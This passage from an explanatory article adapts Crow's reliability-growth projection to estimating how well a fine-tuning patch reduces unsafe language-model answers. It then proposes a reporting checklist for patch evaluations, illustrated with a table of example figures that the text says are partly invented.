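Engineers who develop missiles or vehicles also run a prototype until it fails, fix the cause and test it again. They often need to estimate how reliable the improved design will be before they can test it. In 1964, Corcoran, Weingarten and Zehna published an early method for estimating reliability after corrective action. Their method allowed for fixes that don't work. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later developed a projection model that is still widely used.

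Crow's model gives each type of failure a fix-effectiveness factor *d*, the fraction of its failure rate that the fix removes. The simplest projection multiplies each type's observed rate by 1 − *d* and adds up the results. If *d* is 0.7 for every type in the running example, the projected failure rate is 0.3 × 2%, or 0.6%.

This is too low, again because of regression to the mean. The observed rates of the known types add up to 2%, but by the Good-Turing estimate their true rates add up to only 1.4%. Crow's model corrects for this by adding the average *d* times *h*, the rate at which new types are still appearing at the end of the test:

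projected rate = Σ (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*) × (observed rate of type *i*) + average *d* × *h*.

Crow estimates *h* from a curve fitted to the times when new types first appeared. Here, the Good-Turing estimate of *h* is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%. The projection becomes 0.6% + 0.7 × 0.6% = 1.02%, a reduction of 49% rather than 70%. The full model also has a term for failures that engineers decide not to fix.

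Engineers often have to choose *d* by judgement, and an optimistic choice makes the projection optimistic too. A developer can measure *d* for each type by re-running the old model on held-out cases as a baseline and comparing the patched model against it.

The analogy with machinery is limited because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything, whereas replacing a weak bolt usually leaves the other parts as they were. Crow's model assumes that a fix affects only the failure it targets. Fine-tuning may reduce failures of types nobody has seen, in which case 1.02% is too high. It may also create failures that the old model never had. If those occurred in 0.3% of answers, the failure rate would be 1.32%, and no analysis of the old model's failures could have predicted the increase. Another limit of the analogy is that people looking for a way round the rules will switch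 to whichever tricks still work.

The projection is therefore best used for planning. It can show that another round of fixes to known types would gain little, or that the developer should put more effort into finding new types.

### What to report

Evaluators often leave out information that readers need to judge a result. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report the exact model version, checks on automatic graders, the number of runs and measures of uncertainty. They should also state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance.

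Most of those items also apply to a patch evaluation. But the checklist doesn't include whether the test cases were past failures, or how many versions the developer tried before choosing one. A report on a patch needs both, and should cover the following points in order.

1. The target quantity and the analysis, including the size of the test and the result that would count as failure. The developer should fix these before training and put them on record with a date, as OpenAI's researchers did for their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour.
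2. The rule that selected the flagged cases, with the number of answers per prompt.
3. The null re-run.
4. The results on held-out flagged cases, on ordinary traffic and on the transfer tests, with the old model's score beside each one.
5. The grader's errors on both models' answers.
6. The change in refusals of harmless requests.
7. A 95% interval for every estimate, with a note of what it leaves out.
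8. The number of patches tried, how the developer chose among them, and how often anyone had used the final test set before.

The next table applies the standard to the running example. The failure rates for the flagged prompts, ordinary traffic and agent tasks are those used earlier, and the rest are invented to be consistent with them. The flagged prompts come in families of five, so the intervals for tests based on them account for prompts in the same family giving similar results.

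| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Target and analysis | Relative change in the true failure rate on ordinary traffic, from one answer by each model to 10,000 fresh random prompts. Recorded before training. The patch fails if the interval includes zero. |
| Selection rule | One answer to each of 10,000 random prompts. The classifier flagged 200, and the developer trained on all of them. |
| Null re-run | The old model failed on 18.3% of the flagged prompts, with ten new answers to each. This is an 82% drop with no patch. |
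| Held-out flagged cases | 18.3% for the old model and 12.8% for patches trained without the same family. Difference 5.5 points (1.8 to 9.2). |
| Ordinary traffic | 200 unsafe answers from the old model and 140 from the patched one. Reduction 30% (15% to 43%). |
| Transfer: paraphrases | 10% for the old model and 7% for the patched one. Difference 3 points (0.1 to 5.9). |
| Transfer: agent tasks | 12 failures in 300 tasks for the old model and 8 for the patched one. Reduction 33%, but the interval runs from a 72% reduction to a 61% increase. |
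| Grader error | People read all 340 flagged answers from the traffic test and a random 3,000 unflagged answers from each model. They found no mistakes. |
| Over-refusal | Of 500 harmless look-alikes, the old model refused 25 and the patched model 30. Increase 1 point (from a 1.8-point fall to a 3.8-point rise). |
| Patches tried | One. The developer trained five more only for the held-out test. Nobody had used the traffic sample before. |

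The intervals don't account for grading errors. A check of 3,000 unflagged answers found no missed failures, but the miss rate could still be up to 0.1%, or about 10 unsafe answers among the rest of each model's answers. The reduction would be 25% if only the patched model had these missed failures, and 33% if only the old model did. The human readers could also have made mistakes.

The interval also applies only to this patched model, not to another training run of the same recipe.

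The original announcement said the patch reduced unsafe answers by 87%. The corrected announcement would read: "On ordinary traffic, the patch reduced unsafe answers from 2.0% to 1.4%, a fall of 30% (95% interval 15% to 43%). That is about 6,000 fewer unsafe answers per million prompts (2,700 to 9,300). We found no clear change in refusals of harmless requests, and our test of agent tasks was too small to show whether the patch helps with them."
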